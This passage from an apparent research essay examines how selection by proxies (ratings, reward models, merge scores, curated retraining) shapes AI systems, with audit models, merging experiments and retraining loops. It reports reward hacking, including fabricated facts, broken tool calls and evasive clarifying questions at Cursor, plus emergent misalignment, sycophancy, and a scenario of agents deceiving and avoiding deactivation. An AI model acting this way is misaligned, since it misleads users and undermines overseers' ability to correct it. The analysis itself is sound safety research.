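Reputation raises the outcome weight if customers learn how a product performed and know which product to blame. A programmer may switch assistants if the code they accepted crashes the next day. But someone who loses a friend after following a chatbot's bad advice about a quarrel may never connect the loss with the chatbot. Reputation is another proxy when it is built on impressions like those in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues, where participants trusted the flattering system more and often called it "objective" or "fair".

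Business buyers can do better by auditing some of the work. Suppose a buyer pays by results on the tasks it audits and by appearance on the rest, and suppliers spread in proportion to what they earn. Without fines, the outcome weight equals the share of tasks audited. With the earlier numbers for the two-type model, revising agents would need the buyer to audit about 42 percent of tasks. If the supplier also pays a fine for every failure an audit finds, auditing 20 percent is enough when the fine is about 1.5 times the payment for a task. If the buyer audits only 2 percent, the fine has to be about 26 times the payment.

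Wang and colleagues tested audits of this kind during training. Their models learned from a *reward model*, which scores answers as a stand-in for human preferences, and the researchers used two stronger reward models as the measure of true quality. Without audits, 41 to 66 percent of the final gain in score had no matching gain in quality, though quality mostly stopped improving rather than fell. The models' faults depended on which reward model they were trained on. One gave higher scores to confident detail, and models trained on it invented facts about nonexistent things in at least 97 percent of tests. Another gave higher scores to displays of diligence, and models trained on it left most factual questions unanswered.

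In the audited version, an audit replaced the usual score with the measure of true quality and added a fine if the gap between the two was large. With the expected fine held constant, frequent audits with small fines worked better than rare audits with large fines, which were barely better than no audits. This advantage is partly due to the design, because each extra audit also makes the reward depend directly on quality. Random audits were as efficient as audits that targeted suspicious answers. Wang and colleagues also found a first sign that models under targeted audits learned to stay just below the threshold that triggered one.

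Legal liability penalizes developers only if someone discovers the harm, traces it to the product and wins a case. Section 5 of the US Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive commercial practices, and El and Zou argue that an invented product detail could violate it. The Decoder mentions lawsuits that blame Google's Gemini for a man's suicide and accuse ChatGPT of validating a teenager's suicidal thoughts. Such cases give developers a reason to prevent rare, severe harms but little reason to prevent everyday ones, since few people would sue over an apology they never made.

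However, a ruling against one model's behavior could affect every copy at once. Like the shared failures described earlier, it would then reduce a lineage's long-run growth by more than its average effect alone would.

Some providers block certain kinds of training entirely. OpenAI rejected El and Zou's attempt to train GPT-4o-mini on campaign statements through its service because the job was election-related. It had no comparable block on training for sales or social media engagement.

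### What has been measured

The two-type model compares the outcome weight, a, with a threshold set by g, d and c. Existing studies give partial estimates of two of these four quantities.

| Quantity | Nearest measurement | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval lost per unwelcome correction (g) | Cheng and colleagues' participants rated critical replies about 8 to 13 percent lower than flattering ones | Choices by paying users |
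| Share of tasks on which approval misleads (d) | Eleven models sided with 51 percent of posters whom the Reddit community had judged wrong | How often such conflicts between approval and good advice arise in ordinary use |
| Score given up to check work (c) | None from a real market | The same product's ratings with more and less checking |
| Outcome weight (a) | None from a real market | Records that connect launches and sales with audited results |

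Treating survey ratings as fitness is a rough approximation, but it suggests that g is near 0.1, below the 0.3 in the earlier example. With c and d unchanged, the threshold falls from 0.42 to about 0.32. Even if checking required no resources, the outcome weight would still need to be roughly 0.1. It is unknown whether real markets reach either figure.

A company that runs A/B tests could estimate how much weight its launch decisions give to user outcomes. It would need to audit how well past candidate systems served their users, then compare candidates with similar ratings and usage. If the company was no more likely to release the more useful ones, its decisions gave outcomes almost no weight beyond what the metrics already captured.

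## Merging models chosen by their scores

Anyone can download an openly published model and combine it with others. *Model merging* combines models by arithmetic on their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, without further training. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes it as a mainstream part of language-model development. The replicator equation assumes that each successor copies one parent, but a merged model has several.

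### Averaging weights and adding differences

Merging usually starts from models that developers have fine-tuned, or trained further, from the same *base model*. Let θ₀ be the base model's weights and θᵢ the weights of fine-tuned model i. The *task vector* is the change that fine-tuning made:

vᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀

A merge adds some multiple of each task vector to the base:

θ_merged = θ₀ + λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + …

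Suppose a base model has only two weights, (2, 5). Training on Japanese changes them to (3, 5), and training on math changes them to (2.2, 4), so the task vectors are (1, 0) and (0.2, −1). Adding both to the base model gives (3.2, 4). Adding half of each gives (2.6, 4.5), which is also the average of the two fine-tuned models. The average keeps only half of each change, while the full sum moves the first weight further than either training run did.

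Averaging makes sense only if a given weight has a similar function in each parent. Two networks trained separately from scratch can compute the same thing with their internal units in a different order, so averaging their weights mixes unrelated features. Fine-tuning from a shared base mostly preserves the order. It also keeps the models' weights close together, and Song and Zheng give a standard bound under which the harm from averaging grows at most with the square of the distance between the parents.

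Some rules edit the task vectors before combining them. TIES drops small changes and picks one direction for each weight that some vectors raise and others lower. DARE drops changes at random and enlarges the rest to compensate.

### Evolving the recipe

People at first chose parents and proportions by intuition. Sakana AI's *Evolutionary Model Merge* (2024) replaced this with a search. The Japanese company wanted a model that could solve math problems in Japanese, so it took one Japanese language model and two English math models as parents. The search works like this:

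1. Generate a batch of recipes, each of which sets how much of each parent goes into the merge. A recipe can also stack layers from different parents.
2. Build the merged models and score them on practice problems.
3. Keep the recipes with the highest scores and vary them to make the next batch.
4. Repeat, in this case for 100 to 150 generations, and keep the best model.

Sakana AI then tested the winner once on separate problems, where it did much better than any of its parents. It also did well on nine general Japanese tests that the search had never used to score it, beating some models ten times its size. In this case, the unmeasured traits that came with the measured one were desirable.

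Sakana AI's *Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (2025) evolves a population of models that compete for credit on individual training examples, which rewards specialists. It pairs models so that each is strong where the other is weak, and it also evolves the points at which the merged model switches from one parent's weights to the other's. Later evolutionary merging methods include *EvoGM* (2026) and *Model Merging to Evolution* (2026).

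### When a successor has two parents

Selection happens when developers choose the parent models, when a search picks among merging recipes, and when other people decide which merged models to build on. According to Sakana AI, merged models dominated a leading ranking of open models in 2024, so anyone who picked parents from the top of that ranking would often have been combining models that were already merges.

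In Sakana AI's first method, the parent models never change and only the recipes evolve. A recipe passes to the next generation intact or with small changes, so the replicator equation describes the recipes fairly well. The equation fits less well when the merged models become parents themselves. If a merged model's trait were the average of its parents' traits, and developers merged random pairs in equal parts, the variance of the trait would halve every generation and selection would soon have little variation to act on.

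A model's fitness as a parent also depends on which model it is merged with. *Model soups need only one ingredient* (2026) merged all 2,415 pairs from a set of 70 models. Many merges did worse on both familiar and new kinds of data. The only pairs that improved on both were those whose fine-tuning had changed the weights in similar directions.

### Merging a misaligned model

Merging doesn't simply average models' traits either. In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) studied models that other researchers had fine-tuned on bad medical advice or risky financial advice. Such models also give harmful answers to unrelated questions, a side effect called *emergent misalignment*. The two researchers merged the models' adapters, small sets of added weights that hold the fine-tuning changes, and measured how much emergent misalignment remained.

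| Share of the partner in the merge | Partner also misaligned | Benign partner |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 89% and 92% | 78% and 77% |
| 25% | 84% and 86% | 51% and 30% |
| 40% | 96% and 83% | 10% and 5% |
| 50% | 95% and 92% | About 1% |

In each pair of figures, the first is for a Qwen model and the second is for a Llama model. The medical and financial models had learned to give different bad advice, but both had the broad misalignment. Merging them preserved most of that misalignment. An equal merge with a benign model removed nearly all of it, whereas simple averaging would have left half.

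This makes a rare fault much harder to spread. Suppose a fault survives whole when both parents have it and vanishes when only one does. Developers merge random pairs in equal parts, and they are w times as likely to choose a model with the fault as one without it. If a share p of the population has the fault, its share among the chosen parents is

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p)

and its share among their successors is q². With w = 3, the fault spreads only if it starts above 25 percent. In general, the starting share has to exceed 1/(w − 1)², so with w = 2 or less the fault declines unless every model has it. With exact copying, any advantage at all would let it spread in a large population.

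The protection fails if developers pick parents that already share the fault, for instance because they all trained on the same flawed ratings. It also weakens if a search can set the proportions, since a merge that is nine-tenths one parent is nearly a copy of it. Merging can dilute good traits too. If the habit of checking a proxy is equally fragile, a few revising agents would struggle to spread through a population of fixed-proxy agents by merging, even if the selector preferred them. Nobody appears to have measured how well that habit survives merging.

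### The narrow harm that remains

The bad advice that the models had been trained to give survived merging better than their broad misalignment did. When a benign partner made up 40 percent of the merge, the Qwen medical model kept 10 percent of its broad misalignment but 37 percent of its tendency to give bad medical advice. Across four models and seven mixing proportions, the bad advice survived significantly better in 22 of 28 comparisons, and the reverse never happened. A developer who tested a merged model with general questions could conclude that the problem was gone while the model was still giving dangerous answers about medicine.

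Zhou and Rodolà scaled the benign adapters to the same size as the misaligned ones to keep both effects measurable. Without this scaling, one strongly aligned adapter removed both harms even when it made up only a tenth of the merge. They tested adapters rather than whole models. A language model judged the answers, though it agreed with a human on 90 percent of a small sample.

*Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026) cites earlier work by Hammoud and colleagues in which one misaligned model compromised the safety of the aligned models it was merged with.

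The size of a task vector also matters. *Asymmetric Collapse* merged a small model trained to recognize harmful prompts with one trained to refuse them. Under all four merging rules tested, the merged model kept the refusals but largely lost the recognition, because the refusal vector was four to five times larger in each layer and dominated the merge. This is a problem for revising agents, which need both a check and a response to it, since a merge can apparently keep the response and lose the check.

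Merging models may also fail to produce an ability that the original models lack. Zhou and Rodolà tested "activation oracles", models that answer questions about another model's internal activity. An oracle trained on two tasks together extracted a secret word from another model 23.7 percent of the time. Oracles trained on only one of the tasks succeeded at most 9.5 percent of the time, and merges of those oracles at most 12.6 percent. If the ability to check a proxy depends on skills that have to develop together, merging specialist models may not produce it.

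### Putting safety back

Merging can also repair a model. Fine-tuning often makes a model less safe, even when the training data are harmless. In *SafeMERGE*, Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four models on school math or biomedical questions, and trained a second version of each to answer harmful requests safely.

Their method then measures how closely the fine-tuning change in each layer follows the direction of safety, which it takes to be the difference between an aligned model and its unaligned base. If the match is too weak, it blends the layer with the corresponding layer of the safe model. Djuhera and colleagues compared three blending rules. The table gives results for two of the models after training on math, with the share of harmful requests that drew an unsafe answer.

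| | Llama-3.1: math accuracy | Llama-3.1: unsafe answers | Qwen-2.5: math accuracy | Qwen-2.5: unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 73.8% | 11.3% | 54.6% | 14.2% |
| Fine-tuned on math | 78.2% | 28.3% | 77.0% | 22.1% |
| Merged, weighted average | 78.5% | 8.8% | 78.4% | 10.1% |
| Merged, DARE | 78.2% | 9.5% | 78.1% | 10.3% |
| Merged, TIES | 74.2% | 12.9% | 56.7% | 15.5% |

The weighted average and DARE restored safety without losing math ability, while TIES mostly undid the fine-tuning. In Zhou and Rodolà's comparison, TIES was also among the merging rules that removed the most misalignment and the most trained behavior. It seems to weaken whatever fine-tuning added.

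Djuhera and colleagues appear to have tuned their settings on some of the same tests that they report, which probably inflates the results a little. But the improvement is large, and it also appeared on a second set of harmful requests. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues, in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs*, similarly found that mixing in an alignment vector made specialist models safer while preserving their usefulness. In both cases, the researchers deliberately chose a safe parent. A search that scored only math would have gained little from choosing one, since for Llama-3.1 the gain in accuracy over the fine-tuned model was just 0.3 points.

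### The recipe that the score picks

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged base models with their instruction-tuned versions, which developers have trained to follow requests and behave safely. They tried nine proportions and measured many traits of each merge. Their results for Gemma-3-12B show which proportion an evolutionary search would pick, although they did not run one. In the table below, "knowledge" is accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, and "safety" is the score on ToxiGen, a toxicity test on which higher scores are safer. The last column combines the two scores, weighting safety at 20 percent and knowledge at 80 percent.

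| Share of the instruction-tuned model | Knowledge | Safety | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (base model) | 42.4 | 43.2 | 42.5 |
| 40% | **44.3** | 43.3 | 44.1 |
| 70% | 43.2 | 54.6 | 45.5 |
| 90% | 41.4 | 58.2 | 44.8 |
| 100% | 39.8 | **86.4** | **49.1** |

A search that scored merges only on knowledge would pick the 40 percent merge, which scores higher than both parent models. Its confidence also matches its accuracy far better than the instruction-tuned model's does. But it is no safer than the base model, and its success rate at following precise instructions is 41 percent instead of 77. The search would keep the base model's lack of safety only because the score didn't penalize it.

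Giving safety a weight above about 10 percent changes the choice to the unmerged instruction-tuned model. That weight works much like the outcome weight in the two-type model, except that ToxiGen is only a proxy for safety. A long enough search might find merges that do well on ToxiGen and badly elsewhere. A minimum safety score, which acts as a veto, would also work.

Mixing in just 10 percent of the base model removes most of the safety, lowering the score from 86.4 to 58.2. Hu and colleagues argue that any such merge is at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. Their results for Qwen-2.5-7B don't quite support this. Most of its merges scored slightly below the base model on ToxiGen, and the merge that was 90 percent instruction-tuned scored 58.1, compared with the base model's 60.3. The differences are small, but a developer can't assume that a merge will score between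 its parent models.

### From unsafe behavior to a wrong objective

Selection by score is limited to the parent models available, and training for capability can make those models less safe before any merging begins. Liu, Fu and Ho (2026), in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, trained three small models for 500 steps using methods in which a model learns from material it generates. The models got better at reasoning, but their refusal rates on harmful requests fell from 96–99 percent to 70–75 percent. Each run trained a single model, with no merging or competing population, although Liu and colleagues call the process evolution.

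They also found a partial remedy. They identified the internal features that drive refusals, less than 2 percent of the total, and added a penalty for changing them during training. The refusal rate then stayed above 95 percent, with similar gains in capability. However, the models trained with the penalty may have refused up to 18 percent of harmless requests. The paper also gives two different values for the penalty's strength, 0.1 and 0.8.

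All these experiments measure behavior, such as refusing a request or giving bad advice. A model that stops refusing has become less safe, but it has not necessarily acquired a wrong objective that it pursues competently, as the agent in the coin game did. No one appears to have published an experiment that evolves merges on a proxy for many generations and then tests what the winning models pursue when the proxy and the intended objective favor different actions.

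Such an experiment would take fairly little compute, because merging needs no training. Researchers could start with coding models, some of which check whether their accepted code works. One search would score merges only on how often programmers accept their code, another would also audit whether the code runs, and a control would pick merge recipes at random. The researchers would then give all the chosen merges tasks on which programmers prefer broken code, along with clear evidence that the code fails. If the merges selected for acceptance kept writing broken code more often than the randomly chosen ones, selection would have favored models that pursue a fixed proxy.

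## Repeated retraining on selected outputs

A successor can inherit from a model by training on its outputs, without receiving any of its weights. If people or an automatic scorer first pick the outputs they rate highest, each round of retraining is also a round of selection. The population here consists of outputs, not models. A type is a kind of answer or image, and its share is how often the model produces it.

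### From picking favorites to the replicator equation

The image generator Midjourney shows four images for each request, and users enlarge the one they prefer. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the enlarged images, and later models can train on it. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand et al., 2024) models this process mathematically. In each round, the current model generates K candidates, someone picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. Every output x has a reward r(x), and the chance of picking a candidate is e^r(x) divided by the sum of e^r over all K candidates.

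When K is large, that sum is close to K times the average of e^r over the model's outputs. An output therefore appears among the picks e^r/E[e^r] times as often as among the candidates, where E[e^r] is that average. If the next model reproduces the picks exactly, the probability of x changes from pₜ(x) to

pₜ₊₁(x) = pₜ(x) · e^r(x) / E[e^r]

This is the replicator equation with a fitness of e^r. Suppose one type of output starts at 1 percent of the total and has a reward of 1, while all other outputs have a reward of 0. Each round multiplies the ratio of that type to the others by e, or about 2.72.

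| Round | Share of the rewarded type (also the mean reward) | Variance of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.010 |
| 3 | 17% | 0.140 |
| 5 | 60% | 0.240 |
| 7 | 92% | 0.076 |
| 10 | 99.6% | 0.004 |

When each choice is among four candidates, as in Midjourney, the rewarded type is often missing from the set, so its share reaches only 21 percent after five rounds and passes 50 percent in the seventh.

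Ferbach and colleagues also connect the loop to *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a reward learned from human judgments, with a penalty for moving away from the original model. With many candidates, t rounds of selection and retraining give the same result as RLHF with a penalty of strength 1/t, so each extra round weakens that penalty. Replicator dynamics also describe some reinforcement learning directly. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that they are the limit of standard learning rules as the steps become very small.

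### Reward rises and variety disappears

For any K of at least 2, the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^r_max

where r_max is the highest reward the original model can reach. With many candidates this is a looser form of Fisher's theorem, with the maximum fitness in place of the mean. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average climbs to its maximum and that the variance of the reward vanishes. If the original model gives the top-scoring outputs some positive probability, the loop ends with those outputs alone, in their original proportions. The proof assumes unlimited data and a model that can represent any distribution.

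The experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In each round a model generated 50,000 images, and the researchers kept 2,500. When the reward was the probability that an image showed an airplane, the model's output collapsed toward airplanes within ten rounds.

*Reference data*, meaning real data or outputs of the original model, can prevent the collapse. If every round mixes in the same reference data, the average of e^r still ends up higher than in the reference data. The model also stays close to that data if the share s of curated outputs in the training set is less than 1/K, where K is the number of candidates. The KL divergence from the reference distribution is then at most ln((1 − s)/(1 − sK)). With four candidates, the guarantee holds only if less than a quarter of the training data is curated.

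Reference data limits how common a type becomes but does not necessarily keep it rare. In the example above, if half of each training set is reference data containing 1 percent of the rewarded type, that type settles at about 23 percent of outputs, compared with about 2 percent if three quarters of each set is reference data.

Mixing also makes the loop less sensitive to small errors in the reward. Without it, a type with a reward of 1.01 eventually displaces one with a reward of 1, even if the difference is a mistake. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) finds that purely synthetic retraining is unstable when the reward changes slightly, while regularized retraining is stable.

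### The reward may be the proxy

These guarantees apply to whatever criterion determines which outputs are picked. If programmers pick code that looks right, r measures how right the code looks. Suppose the type with a reward of 1 is code that looks right but fails. Repeated retraining then raises the share of this failing code from 1 to 60 percent in five rounds, and the theorems still hold.

Ferbach and colleagues found something similar in a second CIFAR-10 experiment, where they rewarded images that a classifier recognized with high confidence, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, and the proportions of the ten classes grew increasingly unequal. When a third of the training data was curated and the rest was real, the proportions stayed roughly equal and the average reward still rose before leveling off.

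*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly separates the verifier's judgment from the truth. In the paper, a model estimates the coefficients of a linear equation, generates data from its estimate, and retrains on the data points a verifier accepts. The verifier accepts points that roughly agree with its own estimate, which may be biased. Filtering reduces random error at first, but in the long run the model converges to the verifier's estimate however strict the verifier is, though strictness changes how fast this happens.

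This can make early progress misleading. If the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 12 and the model starts at 5, the model improves until it reaches 10 and then gets worse as it moves toward 12. Yi and colleagues also retrained an image model that had started with 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds, the version with a verifier drew sharp digits, while the version without one had badly deteriorated. An imperfect verifier can therefore be much better than none, particularly when the model starts worse than the verifier.

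### Judges who reward misalignment

A judge can also be biased toward one of the models being compared. In *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment (Student Abstract)*, Mattsson (2025) represents RLHF as a game between two populations of models under replicator dynamics. Each model gives an aligned or a misaligned answer, and a judge picks the better one. If only one answer is aligned, the judge picks the wrong one with probability ε. The first model wins with probability a if both answers are aligned and with probability c if both are misaligned.

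With a fair judge, a and c are both 0.5, and aligned answers win more often whatever the other model does. Both populations become aligned. Now suppose that ε is 0.1 and the judge strongly prefers the second model's style when both answers are aligned, so that a is 0.05:

| First model's chance of winning | Second model aligned | Second model misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| First model aligned | 0.05 | 0.90 |
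| First model misaligned | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The second model does better with aligned answers whatever the first model does, so its population becomes aligned. The first model then wins 5 percent of the time if it is aligned and 10 percent of the time if it is misaligned and relies on an error, so selection makes it misaligned.

Under the stated payoffs, this outcome is stable only if a is below ε and c is above it, whereas Mattsson gives the condition as both being below ε. If c is also 0.05, the second model gains by becoming misaligned once the first one has, the first then gains by returning to aligned answers, and the two populations cycle. The bias also has to be extreme, since it must outweigh the judge's ordinary error rate.

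Mattsson mentions in passing a problem that may be more common. When both answers to a math question are correct, the judge's choice rewards something other than correctness, such as brevity or an authoritative tone. As models improve, more comparisons will be between two correct answers.

### Several models in one loop

Models also train on each other's outputs, because text and images from many systems end up in the same datasets. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) analyzes two models that each train on a mix of real data, unfiltered synthetic data and curated synthetic data. The synthetic data can come from either model.

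They assume that each training loss has a single minimum and that small changes in a model cause only small changes in the data it produces. Under these assumptions, repeated training converges to one stable point if both models use enough real data. They then examine how that point moves when one model gets more curated data. In a single isolated model, more curation by the right reward improves alignment, which they define as the average reward on a chosen set of test inputs. With two models, the extra data changes the first model, which changes the second, which changes the first again, and these indirect effects can outweigh the direct one.

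Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a captioning model and an image model. Curation pushes the captions in a direction that improves alignment by 1 unit, but at the stable point alignment has fallen by 0.5. However, with the numbers in their example, deviations from that point grow by a factor of about 1.6 with each pass through both models, so retraining would never reach it.

A small change fixes the example. Suppose curation makes captions 1 unit more accurate and 1 unit less detailed. The image model learns from these captions and draws vaguer images. The captioning model then learns from those images and loses 1.5 units of accuracy for every unit of detail lost. This loop does converge, with accuracy 0.5 units lower than before. Curation backfires because it reduces a trait that the reward doesn't measure but the other model depends on.

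In a simulation with simple statistical models, more curation of one model helped that model, but when the two models were strongly coupled, it lowered the other's alignment. The team then trained two image generators on CIFAR-10, one rewarded for warm colors and the other for cool colors. Raising the curated share of the first model's training data from 50 to 60 percent increased that model's reward when no more than 30 percent of its synthetic data came from the other model, and lowered it in a setting where that share was larger. Part of this result is unsurprising, because some of the added "curated" images in that setting came from the other model. The result still matters in practice, because a developer who collects popular images from the web may not know whose preferences made them popular.

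The result was different when two small language models, one that summarized long articles and one that paraphrased short texts, each trained only on the other's data. Each got better on the other's kind of input, while its score on its own task hardly changed. A developer who checked only the original task would have missed most of the training's effect.

Larger networks are harder to analyze. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) extends the setting to any number of models and notes that earlier work mostly covered one or two.

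### When outputs change the preferences that select them

All these models keep the reward fixed, but people's tastes can shift toward what they see. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) models this shift. It describes each output by a list of features and users' taste by a list of weights on those features. The reward is high when the two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. After each round of retraining, taste moves a fraction β of the way toward the average features of the new model's outputs.

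If the model trains only on curated outputs, any distinct output can become the final winner. Once the model and its users are both close enough to one output, the model ends up producing only that output, and users come to prefer it. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in".

If users' tastes drift toward the answers they see, retraining can eliminate an output that they would otherwise have chosen. Suppose 1 percent of a chatbot's answers are blunt and the rest flatter, and users start with a preference for blunt answers worth 0.2 units of reward. With fixed tastes and many candidates, blunt answers would make up half of all answers after 23 rounds. But if tastes move a tenth of the way toward the average answer in each round, blunt answers peak at 1.3 percent in the second round and then die out, because users get used to flattery before they see enough blunt answers.

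Reference data can again change the outcome. Wei and colleagues prove that if the curated share is small enough, the model and its users converge to one equilibrium from any starting point. In their CIFAR-10 experiment without reference data, the airplane share rose from about 10 percent to over 95 percent in 20 rounds when users initially preferred airplanes, and cats came to dominate when users initially preferred cats. With 90 percent reference data, the classes stayed nearly equal in both cases.

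The experiment supports less of the theory than it seems to. Taste moved only 1 percent of the way per round, so it had little time to change, and fixed preferences would also have produced airplanes or cats. The theorem doesn't cover the stable runs either. At the preference strength used, the theorem's condition holds only if curated data makes up less than about one ten-billionth of the training set, but the actual share was 10 percent. The condition is a worst-case bound, and the stable runs suggest that it is far too strict.

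A unique equilibrium can still be a bad one, because it depends on the reference data. Wei and colleagues show how to choose that data to protect particular outputs. They wanted each of four classes to keep a share of at least 8 percent. A reference set designed for this goal met it when the set made up a third of the training data. An evenly mixed set fell short at half of the training data but met the goal at 80 percent. Compared with the designed set, it required a slightly smaller sacrifice at half and a much larger one at 80 percent. A developer could use the same method to protect examples of a model checking its work.

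An automatic judge can also drift as it is retrained. Developers often retrain the reward model on new comparisons of the current model's outputs, hoping to correct the reward model's mistakes. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) finds that this can reinforce those mistakes instead. The model learns to produce poor outputs that the reward model overrates, and those outputs then dominate the data for the next reward model. In small experiments, this was particularly likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. The paper's remedy adds a penalty based on how each output would shift the reward model at its next retraining. In tests with a small Llama model, this led to better-aligned answers than the standard method.

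### How checking could survive

A revising type can survive this loop only if some outputs still show checking when the conditions begin to favor checking. Selection can make those outputs rare, and chance can then leave them out of the training set. Suppose outputs that show checking start at 10 percent of the total and earn 1 unit less reward than the rest. After eight rounds they make up about 0.004 percent of outputs, and a training set of 2,500 examples would have a 91 percent chance of containing none.

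Chance can remove rare outputs even when selection is neutral. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (Riis, 2026) models a process in which each generator's text trains the next generator. If a word has frequency p and the new text contains M words, the chance that the word is missing is (1 − p)^M. A word with a frequency of one in 10,000 has a 37 percent chance of being absent from a text of 10,000 words. If the new text completely replaces the old, and the generator gives unseen words no probability, the loss is permanent. Neural networks usually leave rare outputs a small probability, so a lost output might come back, but only if something rewards it.

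Riis notes that publishing only successful results makes them easier to imitate but can remove the failed attempts and intermediate steps that could teach a learner the process. A model may be trained on finished, working code without the test that caught a mistake in an earlier draft. Examples of checking could then disappear from the training data even though the selector favors the results of checking.

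Using more than one reward can preserve variety without reference data. In *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*, Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) study a loop in which each selection uses one of two rewards, chosen at random. If the two rewards favor clearly different outputs, and all other outputs become less common under the combined process, both favored groups survive. The more distinct the groups are, the closer each group's share comes to the fraction of selections that use its reward.

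Their equation gives a condition for revising outputs. Let a be the share of picks based on audited outcomes, with the rest based on approval. Suppose approval favors fixed-proxy outputs by s units of reward and outcomes favor revising outputs by the same amount. Revising outputs then survive if

a > 1/(1 + e^s)

| Reward gap (s) | Share of outcome-based picks needed | Share of revising outputs when a = 30% |
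|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 7% |
| 3 | 5% | 28% |

If the selector instead added both rewards into one score with the same weights, revising outputs would disappear whenever a was below 50 percent. Separate picks preserve them because a rare type faces little competition in the picks that favor it. Separate picks also preserve fixed-proxy outputs, the bad type, for the same reason.

Besides variety, the loop needs outside information about when the proxy is wrong. This can come, for instance, from running the code, from new human data or from an auditor who doesn't learn from the model's outputs. In *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), models trained on 10 million synthetic answers to arithmetic problems did worse than the model that had generated them. Accuracy nearly doubled when a perfect checker filtered the answers, but no such checker exists for most of what people ask of AI systems.

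### How closely real pipelines resemble the loop

Developers' documents describe parts of this loop, though none describes a pipeline that trains only on its own selected outputs. OpenAI writes that it first trains a base model on ideal responses "written by humans or existing models" and then applies reinforcement learning with several reward signals. Responses from existing models carry old behavior into new ones. The human responses work somewhat like reference data, and using several signals allows outcomes to influence training too. OpenAI doesn't publish the proportions, which determine whether the loop is stable. After withdrawing the flattering GPT-4o update, the company said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it would give long-term user satisfaction much more weight. That is probably a better proxy than an immediate thumbs-up, but it would still depend on the judgment of users whose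 tastes have drifted.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, uses a much faster loop, which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. The company deploys a version of its coding model, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the weights and tests the result. It can release a new version as often as every five hours. In an A/B test, the share of the model's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28 percent, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. Whether an edit stays in the code measures the intended objective more closely than whether the programmer first accepts it.

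The model still found ways to raise its reward without helping users. Cursor at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so the model learned to make broken calls on tasks it would probably fail, because these weren't penalized. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. To an observer, this would have looked like the caution one would want from a revising agent. Engineers monitoring the model noticed that it was making fewer edits and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder for a model to exploit the reward in this way with real users than in a simulated test, and that a higher reward means a better model "if our reward truly captures what users want". In both cases the reward failed to capture this, and people outside the loop had to correct it.

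Cursor also trains the model behind Tab, its autocomplete feature, on users' responses. It needs only 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next training step. One new version made 21 percent fewer suggestions and had a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. Together, these changes mean about 1 percent more accepted suggestions than before. The new model mostly withheld suggestions that programmers would have rejected, which spares them interruptions but doesn't show that the accepted code got better.

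Cognition, which makes the coding tool Windsurf, similarly writes that feedback from production directly drives its training runs. It describes the reward for each sample as a proxy for a statistic measured across all users.

These pipelines differ from the model of Ferbach and colleagues because engineers keep changing the reward and tests can stop a release, but they have the same basic form. If each round takes five hours, a company could complete more than 30 in a week. In the simplest version of the loop, a type that earned just 0.2 units more reward than the rest would grow from 1 percent to more than 80 percent in that time.

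## Whether human control of copying keeps selection on target

When Cursor's model learned to avoid risky edits, engineers noticed and changed the reward. Nobody makes such corrections when evolution happens in the wild. Researchers disagree about how much that difference matters for AI, and they have mainly debated whether selection will make AI systems selfish.

### Selfish or domesticated

Hendrycks argues that competition between developers favors selfish agents. In one scenario, companies give their agents goals along with limits such as "don't break the law", and less responsible companies weaken that limit to "don't get caught breaking the law". An agent with the weaker limit may seldom break the law, but it does better than a strict agent whenever it can profit from a violation that nobody will notice. Hendrycks expects the agents that spread this way to deceive people, seek power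 and avoid deactivation, and calls this combination selfishness. Some developers might still build altruistic agents, but others would outcompete them.

Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions for selection, but argue that a process can meet these minimal conditions and still differ greatly from evolution in the wild. They use a framework by Godfrey-Smith to place evolving populations along several dimensions, from clearly Darwinian cases to marginal ones.

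| Dimension | Typical natural selection | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation and recombination | Largely deliberate changes by engineers |
| Size of changes | Usually small | Often large, including complete redesigns |
| Inheritance | From a few parents | Also from rival lineages, as developers share and copy ideas |
| What determines copying | Blind natural processes | Choices by people who can plan ahead |

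The framework also covers how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own traits rather than accident. But Boudry and Friederich put most weight on the last row of the table. Biologists usually call animals domesticated if people control their reproduction. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions because they vary, inherit traits and differ in how many offspring they leave. Yet breeders have made most of them meek by refusing to breed aggressive ones. They argue that Hendrycks starts from the minimal definition of natural selection but draws a conclusion that follows only from blind selection.

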